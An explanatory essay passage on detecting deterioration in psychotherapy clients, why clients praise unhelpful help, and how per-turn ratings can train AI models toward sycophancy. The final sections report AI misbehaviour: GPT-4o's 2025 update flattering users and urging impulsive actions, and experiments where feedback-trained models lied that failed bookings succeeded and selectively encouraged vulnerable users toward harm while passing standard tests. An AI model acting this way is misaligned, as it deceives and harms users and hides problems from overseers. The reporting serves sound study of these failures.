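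On average, the same therapists believed that 77% of their clients improved and 3.7% got worse. Nearly half said that none of their clients got worse. Walfish and colleagues consider these estimates too optimistic, since studies of routine care find that about a third of clients improve and 8% deteriorate. Their case is weaker for deterioration, because 3.7% is well above the 1.0% that Saxon and colleagues found among British clients who completed therapy. Nobody measured how these therapists' clients were doing, and only 26% of the therapists who received the survey returned it. Less successful therapists may have been less likely to respond.

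The contest allows a more direct comparison because the researchers had both the therapists' opinions and the clients' scores. Walfish and colleagues report that the therapists estimated a positive outcome for 91% of clients, while 40% had one. Researchers have therefore measured the overconfidence, but the claim that it causes therapists to miss declines is still an inference, because neither study checked whether the most confident therapists missed the most declines.

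### How the alarm works

An alarm records the missing starting point. The client fills in the OQ-45 before every session, including the first, and software adds up the score. The software then compares the score with an expected recovery curve, which shows how clients who began at about the same level were usually doing at that stage of therapy.

Lambert describes how Finch, Lambert and Schaalje calculated these curves in 2001 from the records of 11,492 clients at American clinics, counselling centres and private practices. They sorted the clients by starting score into 50 groups of at least 220 people and fitted a curve to each group. Clients tended to improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Once the researchers knew a client's starting score and early progress, adding the diagnosis, age, sex or type of treatment hardly improved the predictions.

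The researchers set two limits around each curve. A client whose score is among the worst 15% for similar clients at that session gets a yellow warning, and one among the worst 10% gets a red warning. Lambert's group treats both as alarms and calls these clients "not on track". The yellow limit is roughly 14 points above the expected score, though the distance varies with the starting score.

Unlike a test of reliable change, the alarm can go off before a client has reliably deteriorated, and even when a client has improved slightly but much less than similar clients. Suppose the nurse had scored 70 at her first therapy session and 78 at her fifth. Her rise of 8 points is too small to count as reliable deterioration. But if similar clients typically score 62 by the fifth session (an invented figure), she is 16 points worse than expected and would probably get a yellow warning.

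The curves come from people in therapy, so they do not show how a client would have done without therapy. A warning means a client is doing worse than most clients who started at the same level. The cause could be the therapy, a divorce or a bad week.

The software sends the therapist a message within seconds, in time for the session. In some versions, a client who triggers a warning also answers 40 questions about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people and recent events. One item is "My therapist seems glad to see me". The therapist receives the answers that indicate a problem, along with a decision tree and a list of possible responses. Lambert calls this package Clinical Support Tools. About a third of flagged clients have problems within the therapy, a third outside it, and a third both.

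Lambert gives the example of a student who was about to marry and kept asking her therapist's opinion of wedding gowns. The therapist first thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then her scores triggered a warning, and her further answers showed she lacked support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a joint session with her parents. The warning led him to reconsider an explanation he had already settled on, although it didn't identify any of these problems.

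Fixed rules based on clinicians' knowledge can also produce useful alarms. In *Comparison of empirically‐derived and rationally‐derived methods for identifying patients at risk*, Lambert and colleagues compared the curves with rules based on clinicians' judgements of what counts as poor progress. The curves were more accurate, but the rules gave earlier warnings and were more likely to identify the most disturbed clients. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking every client's scores the same way each week, whichever formula is used.

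An alarm depends on what the questionnaire covers and what clients report. Låver and colleagues found that patients describe deterioration partly as an overwhelming sense of depletion, and argue that it can occur without any change in symptoms. The OQ-45 helps by covering work and relationships as well as symptoms, but if a client conceals her distress on the form, the alarm will miss it as easily as her therapist does.

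### False alarms

Because few clients deteriorate, even a sensitive alarm is wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose 42 of 550 clients will get worse, and the alarm catches 85% of those 42, or about 36. If it flags 18% of all clients, or 99, about 63 of those flags are false alarms. These figures are only an example, because the rates come from Lambert but not all from the same clinic.

| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
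|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 63 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 445 | 451 |
| Total | 42 | 508 | 550 |

Of the 99 warnings, 63 are false. A flagged client has a 36% chance of getting worse, compared with about 8% for clients in general and 1% for those without a warning.

The example is also fairly favourable, because 18% is toward the low end of the range Lambert reports, from about 11% of clients flagged in one trial to more than 40% in some clinics. One reason the share can exceed 15% is that each session gives a client another chance to cross the limit. If the alarm flagged 40% of the 550 clients and still caught 36 who got worse, 184 of the 220 warnings would be false. In the 2007 address, Lambert put the share of correct warnings at about 20%, which is between the two cases. The same arithmetic would apply to an alarm for users of AI assistants if only a small share of them deteriorated.

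The harm a false alarm does depends on how the therapist responds. If the therapist just asks a few questions about how things are going, four unnecessary conversations may be worth having to catch one client in trouble. Ending or replacing the treatment would be much harder to justify on such evidence. Therapists may also start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

However, most of the "false" alarms in therapy concern people whom the treatment isn't helping. In five trials that Lambert summarises, among flagged clients whose therapists received no warning, 20% ended up reliably worse, 58% showed no reliable change, and only 22% improved. So a therapist who looked into such a warning would usually find a client who had reason to want something different.

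### Whether warnings help clients

An accurate alarm is of little use if therapists can't do anything about the problem. To find out whether they can, Lambert's group ran trials in which therapists treated about half of their clients as usual and received reports on the progress of the other half. In most of the trials, chance decided which clients were in which half. The reports made little difference for clients who were doing well. For flagged clients, the five trials in Lambert's 2007 address had these combined results:

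| What the therapist received | Got worse | No reliable change | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Warnings | 15% | 53% | 33% |
| Warnings, with feedback to the client too | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Warnings and Clinical Support Tools | 8% | 47% | 45% |

Every client in the table had a therapist, and the groups differ only in the information provided. By the time flagged clients first crossed a limit, they had worsened by about 10 points on average. Those whose therapists received no warning then recovered most of that loss and finished slightly worse than they had started. The comparison is essential because a therapist who acted on a warning would often see the client improve afterward even if the action had done nothing.

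Lambert wrote in 2016 that alerting therapists cuts deterioration among at-risk clients by one-third to two-thirds, depending on the method. The figures in the table roughly match that range: warnings alone reduced the rate by a quarter, and warnings with the support tools reduced it by 60%. *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010) pooled six trials and found that with the support tools, deterioration among flagged clients fell from 20.1% to 5.5%, a cut of nearly three-quarters.

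These percentages apply only to flagged clients. If a clinic sees 1,000 people and flags 200 of them, about 40 of the 200 would get worse without warnings. By the rates in the table, warnings alone would reduce that number to 30, and the support tools would reduce it to 16.

The benefits may be smaller elsewhere. Five of the first six trials took place at the same university counselling centre, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the software. The final measure was the same questionnaire that therapists had been watching, and clients who had discussed their scores may have answered it differently. Flagged clients whose therapists received warnings also usually stayed two or three more sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional therapy. That would still be a benefit of the warning, but a clinic that strictly limits sessions could not expect it.

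In Lambert's 2015 list of 12 trials, the benefits differed by setting. Flagged clients benefited by 0.70 to 0.75 standard deviations in the counselling-centre trials with support tools, while the reported benefits in trials at other kinds of clinics ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. A Dutch trial found no overall effect, and its researchers then looked for differences between therapists that might determine whether feedback works. Therapists do differ in how they use feedback, and some of those whom de Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed did not always treat the results as serious reasons to adjust treatment.

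Reviews that include other questionnaires and feedback systems reach more cautious conclusions. Gondek, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues (2016) examined 32 studies and found that in over half of them, clients did significantly better with feedback on at least one outcome. This is a lenient standard, because a study that measures several outcomes has several chances of a positive result. *Negative effects in psychotherapy*, a 2018 commentary, concludes that notifying therapists reduces deterioration and lack of response but has not been found to increase the benefits of therapy more generally.

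*Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and Stuart, 2016) is a Cochrane review covering common mental health disorders in primary care and psychological therapy. In a summary of the findings, Kendrick reports a benefit of 0.22 standard deviations (plausible range 0.09 to 0.35) for clients who were not on track, and about 0.7 fewer sessions for clients who were. Kendrick rates the evidence as low quality and calls for better research, especially in primary care.

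The Cochrane estimate of 0.22 standard deviations is about 4 points on the OQ-45, and even a small average benefit can move a fair number of people back across the threshold for getting worse. If 20% of flagged clients would otherwise get worse, scores follow a bell curve, and feedback shifts everyone by the same amount, the rate would fall to roughly 14%, close to the 15% in Lambert's trials of warnings alone. The Cochrane estimate is therefore compatible with a cut of about a quarter, while the evidence for a cut of two-thirds comes mainly from the support tools at one counselling centre.

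## Why clients approved of help that did them no good

Satisfaction is often a poor guide to whether a person's symptoms have changed. In two large randomised trials, most participants spoke well of help that had no measurable benefit. A clinic that dropped its questionnaires and alarms and just asked clients whether the help was any good could therefore miss some who were getting worse.

### Satisfaction and symptom change

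Pekarik and Wolff (1996), in *Relationship of Satisfaction to Symptom Change, Follow-up Adjustment, and Clinical-Significance*, studied 152 adults at three urban community mental health centres. The clients rated their own problems and filled in a symptom checklist when they arrived, ten weeks later and five months later. The last two times, they also rated their satisfaction with treatment. Pekarik and Wolff compared satisfaction with how much each client had changed, how well they were doing after treatment, and whether they met Jacobson and Truax's standard for clinically significant change. Satisfaction had no statistically significant correlation with any of the measures based on clients' own scores, and it correlated only weakly with the improvement that therapists reported.

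A correlation that isn't significant may still be above zero. With 152 clients, it has to reach about 0.16 to be significant, and a result just below that would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.3. Even at 0.3, satisfaction would be of little use for finding clients in trouble. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 30% of the clients whose outcomes were in the worst tenth would still be more satisfied than the typical client, compared with half if the true correlation were zero.

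Other researchers have found closer links between satisfaction and improvement. *Patient Satisfaction, Use of Services, and One-Year Outcomes*, a study of publicly funded treatment for substance abuse, cites earlier work at veterans' hospitals in which the more satisfied psychiatric inpatients also improved more and were less likely to need readmission. The correlation tends to be higher when researchers measure satisfaction and outcomes at the same time and in a similar format. This may be partly because someone who feels well that day gives more favorable answers to every question. Satisfaction also depends on what patients expected from treatment.

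Pekarik and Wolff also found no significant correlation between satisfaction and clients' state at the end of treatment. Their results therefore don't support the argument, made by some researchers, that satisfaction depends more on how people feel at the end of treatment than on how much they have improved. If that argument were right, a client who went from 50 to 60 on the OQ-45 would be happier with her therapy than one who went from 110 to 90, although the first got worse and the second improved a good deal.

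These studies compare clients with one another, so they don't show what people think of a treatment that has no effect on average. To find that out, researchers need to run a randomised trial and also ask the participants for their opinions of the treatment.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, set out to test whether a steady adult friend could keep boys out of trouble. His staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). Teachers had rated about half of them "difficult" and the rest "average". Psychologists scored the boys on 142 characteristics, including health, intelligence, temper and home life, and sorted them into 325 similar pairs. For nearly every pair, a coin toss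 then decided which boy would get a counsellor. The staff dropped 72 pairs in 1942 because of wartime shortages, leaving 506 boys.

The counsellors visited about twice a month, and the average boy stayed in the programme for five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, and advised their parents. The criminologist Joan McCord reports that over half the boys received tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. The other boy in each pair received no special services.

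Thirty years after the programme ended, McCord and her assistants traced nearly all the men. About two-thirds of the men felt the project had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). On Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who helped with the tracing, described the men's memories of their counsellors as "overwhelmingly positive". Her research assistant Richard Parente, who also helped, recalled men saying that they would otherwise have gone to prison.

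McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, compared the two groups and found that the counselled men had done worse. They had more signs of alcoholism and mental illness, and more stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure. They had less prestigious jobs and found them less satisfying, and more of them had died before age 35. Among men who had committed a crime, those from the counselled group were more likely to have committed another. McCord had expected benefits, and was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch. The team that now runs the project reports on its Northeastern University page, *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, that the counselled men did not do better on any outcome in that follow-up.

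The study does not prove harm, though many writers have since treated it as if it did. Two earlier follow-ups had found no significant difference in crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, later traced the men into old age and found no significant difference in deaths. The table gives the main counts from those three follow-ups.

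| Follow-up | Outcome | Counselled | Not counselled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
| 1948 | Offences charged | 264 | 216 |
| 1948 | Sent to institutions for older offenders | 8 | 15 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Men convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1956 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 2016–2018 (253 pairs) | Died before age 40 | 18 | 14 |
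| 2016–2018 | Died by the end of 2017 | 231 | 215 |

The last follow-up makes a large effect on early death unlikely, but does not exclude a smaller one. Using only complete pairs, Welsh and colleagues estimated that the risk of dying before 40 was 1.15 times as high for the counselled men, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 2.43. They found no significant difference at any cut-off they tried, from 40 to 65, but McCord's cut-off was 35. They have not yet reported on crime, drinking or mental illness in later life.

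McCord could not find 26 of the men in time for the 1978 paper, and she did not analyse the rest as pairs, which lost some of the protection the matching had provided. She repeated the work in 1981 with 241 complete pairs and again reported harm. The finding about repeat offenders covers only men who had committed at least one crime. The programme might have changed which men those were, so the original coin tosses can't guarantee that the two groups of offenders were alike.

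The groups may also have differed slightly from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite the criminologist Gottfredson, who checked 20 characteristics recorded before the programme and found that 19 favoured the boys without counsellors. The differences were small, and many of the characteristics overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 19 out of 20 independent measures would be. The family records are mixed. More of the counselled boys had absent fathers (31%, against 23%), but fewer had unemployed fathers (8%, against 19%).

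If the programme did cause harm, the summer camps may have been the reason rather than the counsellors. McCord came to suspect the camps, where boys who were already getting into trouble had plenty of unsupervised time together. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still considers this explanation well supported. But the counsellors chose who went to camp, and they may have picked the boys most likely to get into trouble anyway. Sayre-McCord also recalls that boys who stayed in the programme longer seemed to do worse, but the length of treatment was not randomly assigned either.

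On this account, the men could have been right that their counsellors were good to them but wrong that the programme had helped them. A man remembers the adult who took him on trips and helped him with arithmetic, but he has less reason to connect a drinking problem at 40 with the boys he met at camp. Whether the programme did harm remains uncertain, but its lack of benefit is much better established, since three follow-ups over 30 years found no clear advantage for the boys who took part in Cabot's programme.

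### Debriefing after a difficult birth

Small, Lumley and colleagues (2000), in *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression*, tested debriefing, a much shorter kind of help that gives people a chance to talk through a distressing event soon after it happens. Many British maternity services already offered it to new mothers, believing that talking could only do good. An earlier trial gave some reason to doubt this, because burn patients who were debriefed were more likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later.

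The researchers recruited 1,041 women at a large Melbourne hospital who had given birth by caesarean section or with the help of forceps or vacuum extraction. All of them received a pamphlet about sources of support. Before going home, a randomly chosen half also had up to an hour to talk with an experienced midwife about the labour, the birth and whatever worried them. Six months later, 917 women returned a postal questionnaire that included the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, on which a score of 13 or more indicates probable depression. In the same questionnaire, the researchers asked the women in the debriefing group what they had thought of the session.

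Of the 463 women who rated their debriefing session, 43% called it very helpful, 51% helpful and 6% unhelpful. But 17% of the women in the debriefing group were probably depressed, compared with 14% of those who had received only a pamphlet.

This difference is too small to show that debriefing made anyone depressed. The odds of depression were 24% higher in the debriefing group, but the plausible range runs from 13% lower to 77% higher. The researchers also telephoned women who had not returned the questionnaire and found eight who reported problems with depression. Six of them had received only the pamphlet, so counting them would narrow the gap.

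The debriefed women also scored lower on seven of the eight parts of a general health survey. Only one difference was significant, on a measure of how far emotional problems interfere with work and daily life (73 against 79 out of 100). If the eight parts were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a third of the time. Small and colleagues concluded that debriefing did not work, and said they could not rule out that it had harmed some women.

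They therefore wrote to the women again four to six years after the births. Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006), in *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, report no significant difference in depression or general mental or physical health. They find this reassuring, though only 51% of the women replied. Among those who had been depressed at six months, 43% of the debriefing group replied, compared with 52% of the others. The second survey could have missed a lasting effect if women who were still unwell were less likely to reply, but it provides no evidence of one.

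The first questionnaire also asked both groups how happy they were with their hospital care as a whole. In the debriefing group 29% were very happy, compared with 28% of the others. So although 94% of the debriefed women praised the session, it made almost no difference to their opinion of the hospital, and the hospital could not have known this without the second group.

Small and colleagues mention two other trials in which debriefing failed to reduce psychological problems but participants still found it helpful. Of six trials of debriefing after childbirth, four found no benefit. The two that found a benefit were the smallest, and both had unusually high rates of depression among the women who were not debriefed.

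### Reasons for mistaken approval

*Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues, 2014) lists 26 ways people can come to believe that a therapy works when it doesn't. Sometimes nothing has changed, but the client or therapist thinks it has. In other cases the client has improved, but because of time, events outside therapy or the hope that any treatment brings. The list explains how clients can approve of therapy that doesn't help them, but it does not establish which of these reasons applied in Melbourne or Massachusetts.

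A client usually feels relief at once, while any harm comes later and is harder to trace. Someone who has just talked to a kind listener about a frightening birth knows that she feels better. If she is depressed four months later, she can attribute it to having a baby who doesn't sleep, and she has little reason to think of that hour in hospital. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that clients can also feel better about a problem that hasn't improved. Early relief can't be the whole explanation in Melbourne, because the women gave their ratings after six months. They must have remembered the relief or valued the session for some other reason.

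People also cannot know how they would have done without the help. Of every 100 women who had the debriefing, about 83 were not depressed at six months, and each of them could reasonably have thought that the session had helped. But about 86 of every 100 women who never had it were not depressed either. Any one of the men who told Parente that they would have gone to prison without the help may have been right about himself, but he had no way to know. By 1956, 158 of the 253 men who had never had a counsellor, or 62%, had no conviction for a serious crime.

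To judge their own progress, clients have to remember where they started. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, randomly assigned students to a study skills course or a waiting list. All of the students rated their skills before the course. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to recall those ratings as accurately as they could. Students who had taken the course tended to remember their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them, while those on the waiting list did not. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it believed it had helped them. They seem to have assumed that a course must help and adjusted their memories to fit.

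A client in therapy could make the same mistake. Suppose she scores 70 on the OQ-45 in January and 70 again five months later. If in June she remembers January as the equivalent of an 85, she will sincerely report a large improvement.

Effort can make people value what they worked for. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) had some female students read obscene passages aloud to a male experimenter before they could join a discussion group, while others took a milder test or none. All then heard a recording of a deliberately dull discussion, and the women who had read the obscene passages rated it highest. Someone who has spent a year and a lot of money on therapy may likewise be reluctant to conclude that it was wasted. But effort probably explains little of what happened in the two trials, because the debriefing lasted an hour at most and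 the boys in Massachusetts had neither paid for their counsellors nor asked for them.

Some clients know they are dissatisfied but don't say so. Rennie (1994), in *Clients' Deference in Psychotherapy*, played 14 clients recordings of sessions they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking. Clients said they had gone along with a therapist's plan they doubted because they did not want to seem critical or hurt someone who was trying to help. Blanchard and Farber (2016), in *Lying in Psychotherapy*, surveyed 547 clients, of whom 73% said they had lied to a therapist about the therapy itself. Common examples were pretending to like the therapist's suggestions and to find the therapy effective.

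Politeness of this kind should matter less when the person asking is not the person who helped. The women in Melbourne answered by post. The men in Massachusetts spoke to strangers several decades after their counsellors had gone, although the callers said they worked for the Youth Study. Most of these people probably meant what they said, since it would be odd for so many to keep up a pretence under those conditions.

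Clients may also have meant something by "helpful" that the researchers weren't measuring. A woman can find it helpful to learn why her doctors decided on a caesarean, whether or not it protects her from depression. A poor boy who went to the seaside with a friendly adult had a good day, even if he later developed high blood pressure. Clients and the people running the service make a mistake when they take this approval as evidence that the help prevented depression or crime.

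### Asking about the help and asking about the person

The OQ-45 is also a self-report, so clients' approval of therapy that didn't help them doesn't show that people are bad at reporting on themselves. Lambert's group counted a client as reliably worse based on her own answers about her sleep, her worries and her work. Clients whose therapists had noticed nothing were reporting their decline on the form every week.

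The same is true of the Melbourne trial, where the women reported their opinion of the session and their symptoms in a single questionnaire. In the debriefing group, 81 women had scores that indicated depression. Only 26 women in that group called the session unhelpful, and at most four others left the question blank. Even if all 30 were depressed, at least 51 of the 81 called the session helpful or very helpful. They reported their depression when the questionnaire asked how they had been feeling, so they were neither hiding it nor unaware of it.

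The fault therefore lay largely in the question clients were asked. To say whether therapy has helped, a client has to remember how she was at the start, imagine how she would be now without it, and judge someone who has probably been kind to her. She can answer the OQ-45 by thinking only about the past week. The clinic has kept her earlier answers, so she doesn't need to remember how she was at the start, and researchers with a comparison group can estimate how clients would have done without therapy.

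Even a question about symptoms can leave too much to the client's judgement. *Client-Perceived Therapist Positive Regard and Psychotherapy Outcome* (Eckert, 1986) distinguishes "rated gain" from "raw gain". Rated gain is the client's own estimate, after therapy, of how much her symptoms have changed. Raw gain is the difference between the symptom checklists she filled in before and after. Both come from the client, but only rated gain depends on her memory of the starting point. If a client scored 70 both times but remembered starting at 85, she would have a large rated gain and a raw gain of zero.

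Questions about a person's state have limits too. Clients can conceal distress on a form, and their scores don't show why they feel as they do. A depressed woman in the Melbourne trial could report her symptoms accurately without knowing whether the debriefing had affected them, and the midwife who had listened to her couldn't tell either.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring. It can reveal that a therapist is rude or often late, and a client who dislikes the service may stop coming before it can help. But it can't replace a measure of how the client is doing. The nurse who checks her shifts with an assistant could honestly give every reply a thumbs-up and report on a questionnaire the same evening that she is sleeping badly and worrying more than she did in January, and she might see no conflict between these answers.

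## How ratings of single answers shape an assistant

If the nurse gives a reply a thumbs-up, her rating can help train the next version of the assistant, which will answer millions of other people. The training data will not include how badly she is sleeping unless somebody asks her.

### From a rating to a trained model

Nobody could rate every reply an assistant might give, so developers use thumbs and choices between two replies to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts people's judgements. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version, which gives each reply a score, r, and fits the scores to the raters' choices:

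P(rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.4 means about 60% of raters would choose the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 1 means 73% would.

The assistant then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from the original model. With ideal training, the result is:

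new probability ∝ original probability × e^(βr)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model is equally likely to agree with him or correct him. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, the odds that a rater prefers it are 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, the trained assistant agrees 60% of the time. At β = 5, the odds of agreeing are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and it agrees 88% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the assistant. Agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support is called sycophancy. If the original model almost never agreed with the mistake, this training would have little agreement to amplify.

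Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models reward agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so ratings can also train an assistant to be more truthful. Companies' own preference models may behave differently. The nurse's assistant could also do well on this test, since everything it told her was accurate.

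Developers often judge the quality of ratings by whether raters agree, but this can't reveal a bias the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't rule out such a bias. Agreement also wouldn't reveal the problem if most raters preferred a comforting answer to a useful one.

### Other signals and release tests

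Companies also use signals other than human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's written principles, along with whether users like the answers. Anthropic combines people's preferences with data it generates from its own view of the ideal character for its assistant, Claude.

OpenAI's written principles, called the Model Spec, include a rule against sycophancy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the principles as a target for training and testing. OpenAI reorganised them around five values in October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Language models judge some replies. For example, OpenAI uses them to grade replies for content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

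Before releasing a new model, companies run it on fixed sets of prompts, let staff try it, and often give it to a small share of users to compare it with the old one. Some tests now cover more than one reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Anthropic's release tests examine user wellbeing in both single replies and longer conversations.

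Written principles can correct for some of the raters' bias, because a grading model that applies them can penalise flattery that a user enjoyed. But if the model reads the nurse's conversations one at a time, each reply will look accurate and kind, as it did to her. To mark the replies down, it would need a principle about repeated reassurance and a record covering many nights. Even then, it would be grading the assistant's conduct, with no information about how the nurse was doing.

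Companies that train against sycophancy still care how an answer feels to the user. In late 2025, Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback. This pushback could feel excessive to users, and Anthropic had reduced the tendency in Opus, which still did very well on the company's main sycophancy test.

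### Two objectives

A developer who trains on per-turn ratings and one who wants users to be better off are maximising different quantities:

| | What the developer maximises |
|---|---|
| Ratings | E[rating of this reply, given the conversation so far], at every turn |
| Outcomes | E[user's state at a later date with the assistant − user's state at that date without it] |

E stands for the expected value, or average. The later date might be three months away.

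Maximising ratings gives the best outcomes if, at every point in every conversation, the reply with the highest expected rating is also the one that leaves the user best off later. "Later" includes everything that follows from the reply, such as whether the user asks again tomorrow or stops talking to colleagues about work. In practice, the effects of a reply must either appear before the rating or be predictable to the rater. Users whose messages look alike must also need the same reply, because the assistant has no other way to tell them apart. Ratings must also match outcomes among the highest-rated replies, since training pushes the assistant towards those. A good correlation across ordinary replies doesn't guarantee this.

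A request to fix a short program comes close to meeting these conditions, because the user can run the program and see whether it works, but a request for reassurance does not. Even when the conditions hold, the best available reply could leave a user worse off than having no assistant, because raters compare replies only with one another.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a user's immediate rating depends on the outcome she expects after reading the reply, and that the reply can change what she expects. An assistant can therefore get a higher rating by improving her prospects or by making her too optimistic about them.

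### An invented example

Suppose people rate replies from 0 to 1, and a researcher measures users' wellbeing from 0 to 100. Without an assistant, users' wellbeing would stay the same on average.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating per turn | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Effect of one conversation on wellbeing | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Effect of 100 conversations | −20 | +10 |

A user who started at 60 would end at 40 with A and at 70 with B. Yet A has the higher average rating whether the company compares the first conversation or the hundredth. If the ratings are thumbs up or down, so that 0.80 means 80% are positive, the company needs only about 1,000 ratings of each assistant to be confident that users prefer A.

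The loss of wellbeing is much harder to notice. Suppose a person's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 points because of sleep, work and other ordinary things. The difference between two days then has a standard deviation of about 7 (5 × √2). After a conversation with A, a user would feel worse than the day before about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.2 points, a researcher would need to measure nearly 10,000 people the day before and the day after one conversation. With a comparison group, she would need about 20,000 people in each group.

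The loss would be much easier to detect after 100 conversations. By the formula for reliable change, a change of about 14 points on this scale is too large to be explained by daily variation, and the average user of A would lose that much by the 70th conversation. Even if other events in people's lives moved their scores by about 15 points over the same period, a trial with 25 people in each group would almost certainly detect a 20-point loss. A developer looking for slow harm therefore gains more by waiting than by measuring a huge number of people the next day.

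The example assumes that the losses add up. If half of the accumulated loss faded between conversations, the total would never exceed 0.4 points, and A would do hardly any damage. The example shows that ratings and outcomes can diverge without anyone noticing, but whether they do in real use depends on how long the effects last.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

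The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

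The new version generally did well on the fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

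About two days after the release, the company concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started the full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user comparisons look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

OpenAI could act quickly partly because anyone who read a few replies could see the flattery. An update that made assistants answer the nurse's nightly questions slightly more readily would probably not have caused an outcry in three days. The account doesn't measure what the update did to users, so it is evidence about how the company's tests failed, not about how many people got worse.

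OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But most of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were still satisfied 30 years later with a programme that had no clear benefit.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) goes somewhat further. It says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. OpenAI also says that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and it introduced reminders to take a break. However, it treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, so the nurse, who comes back every night, would count as a success.

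### Experiments on training with users' reactions

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback from simulated users played by language models. In each round, the simulated users talked with the latest version and gave it positive or negative feedback, which the researchers used to train the next version.

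One task was to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

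Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An average over all users would have hidden the problem too. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the assistant began talking users out of booking.

The experiment used simulated users, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. The harmful replies were also plain enough for a reader to recognise, unlike those in the nurse's case.

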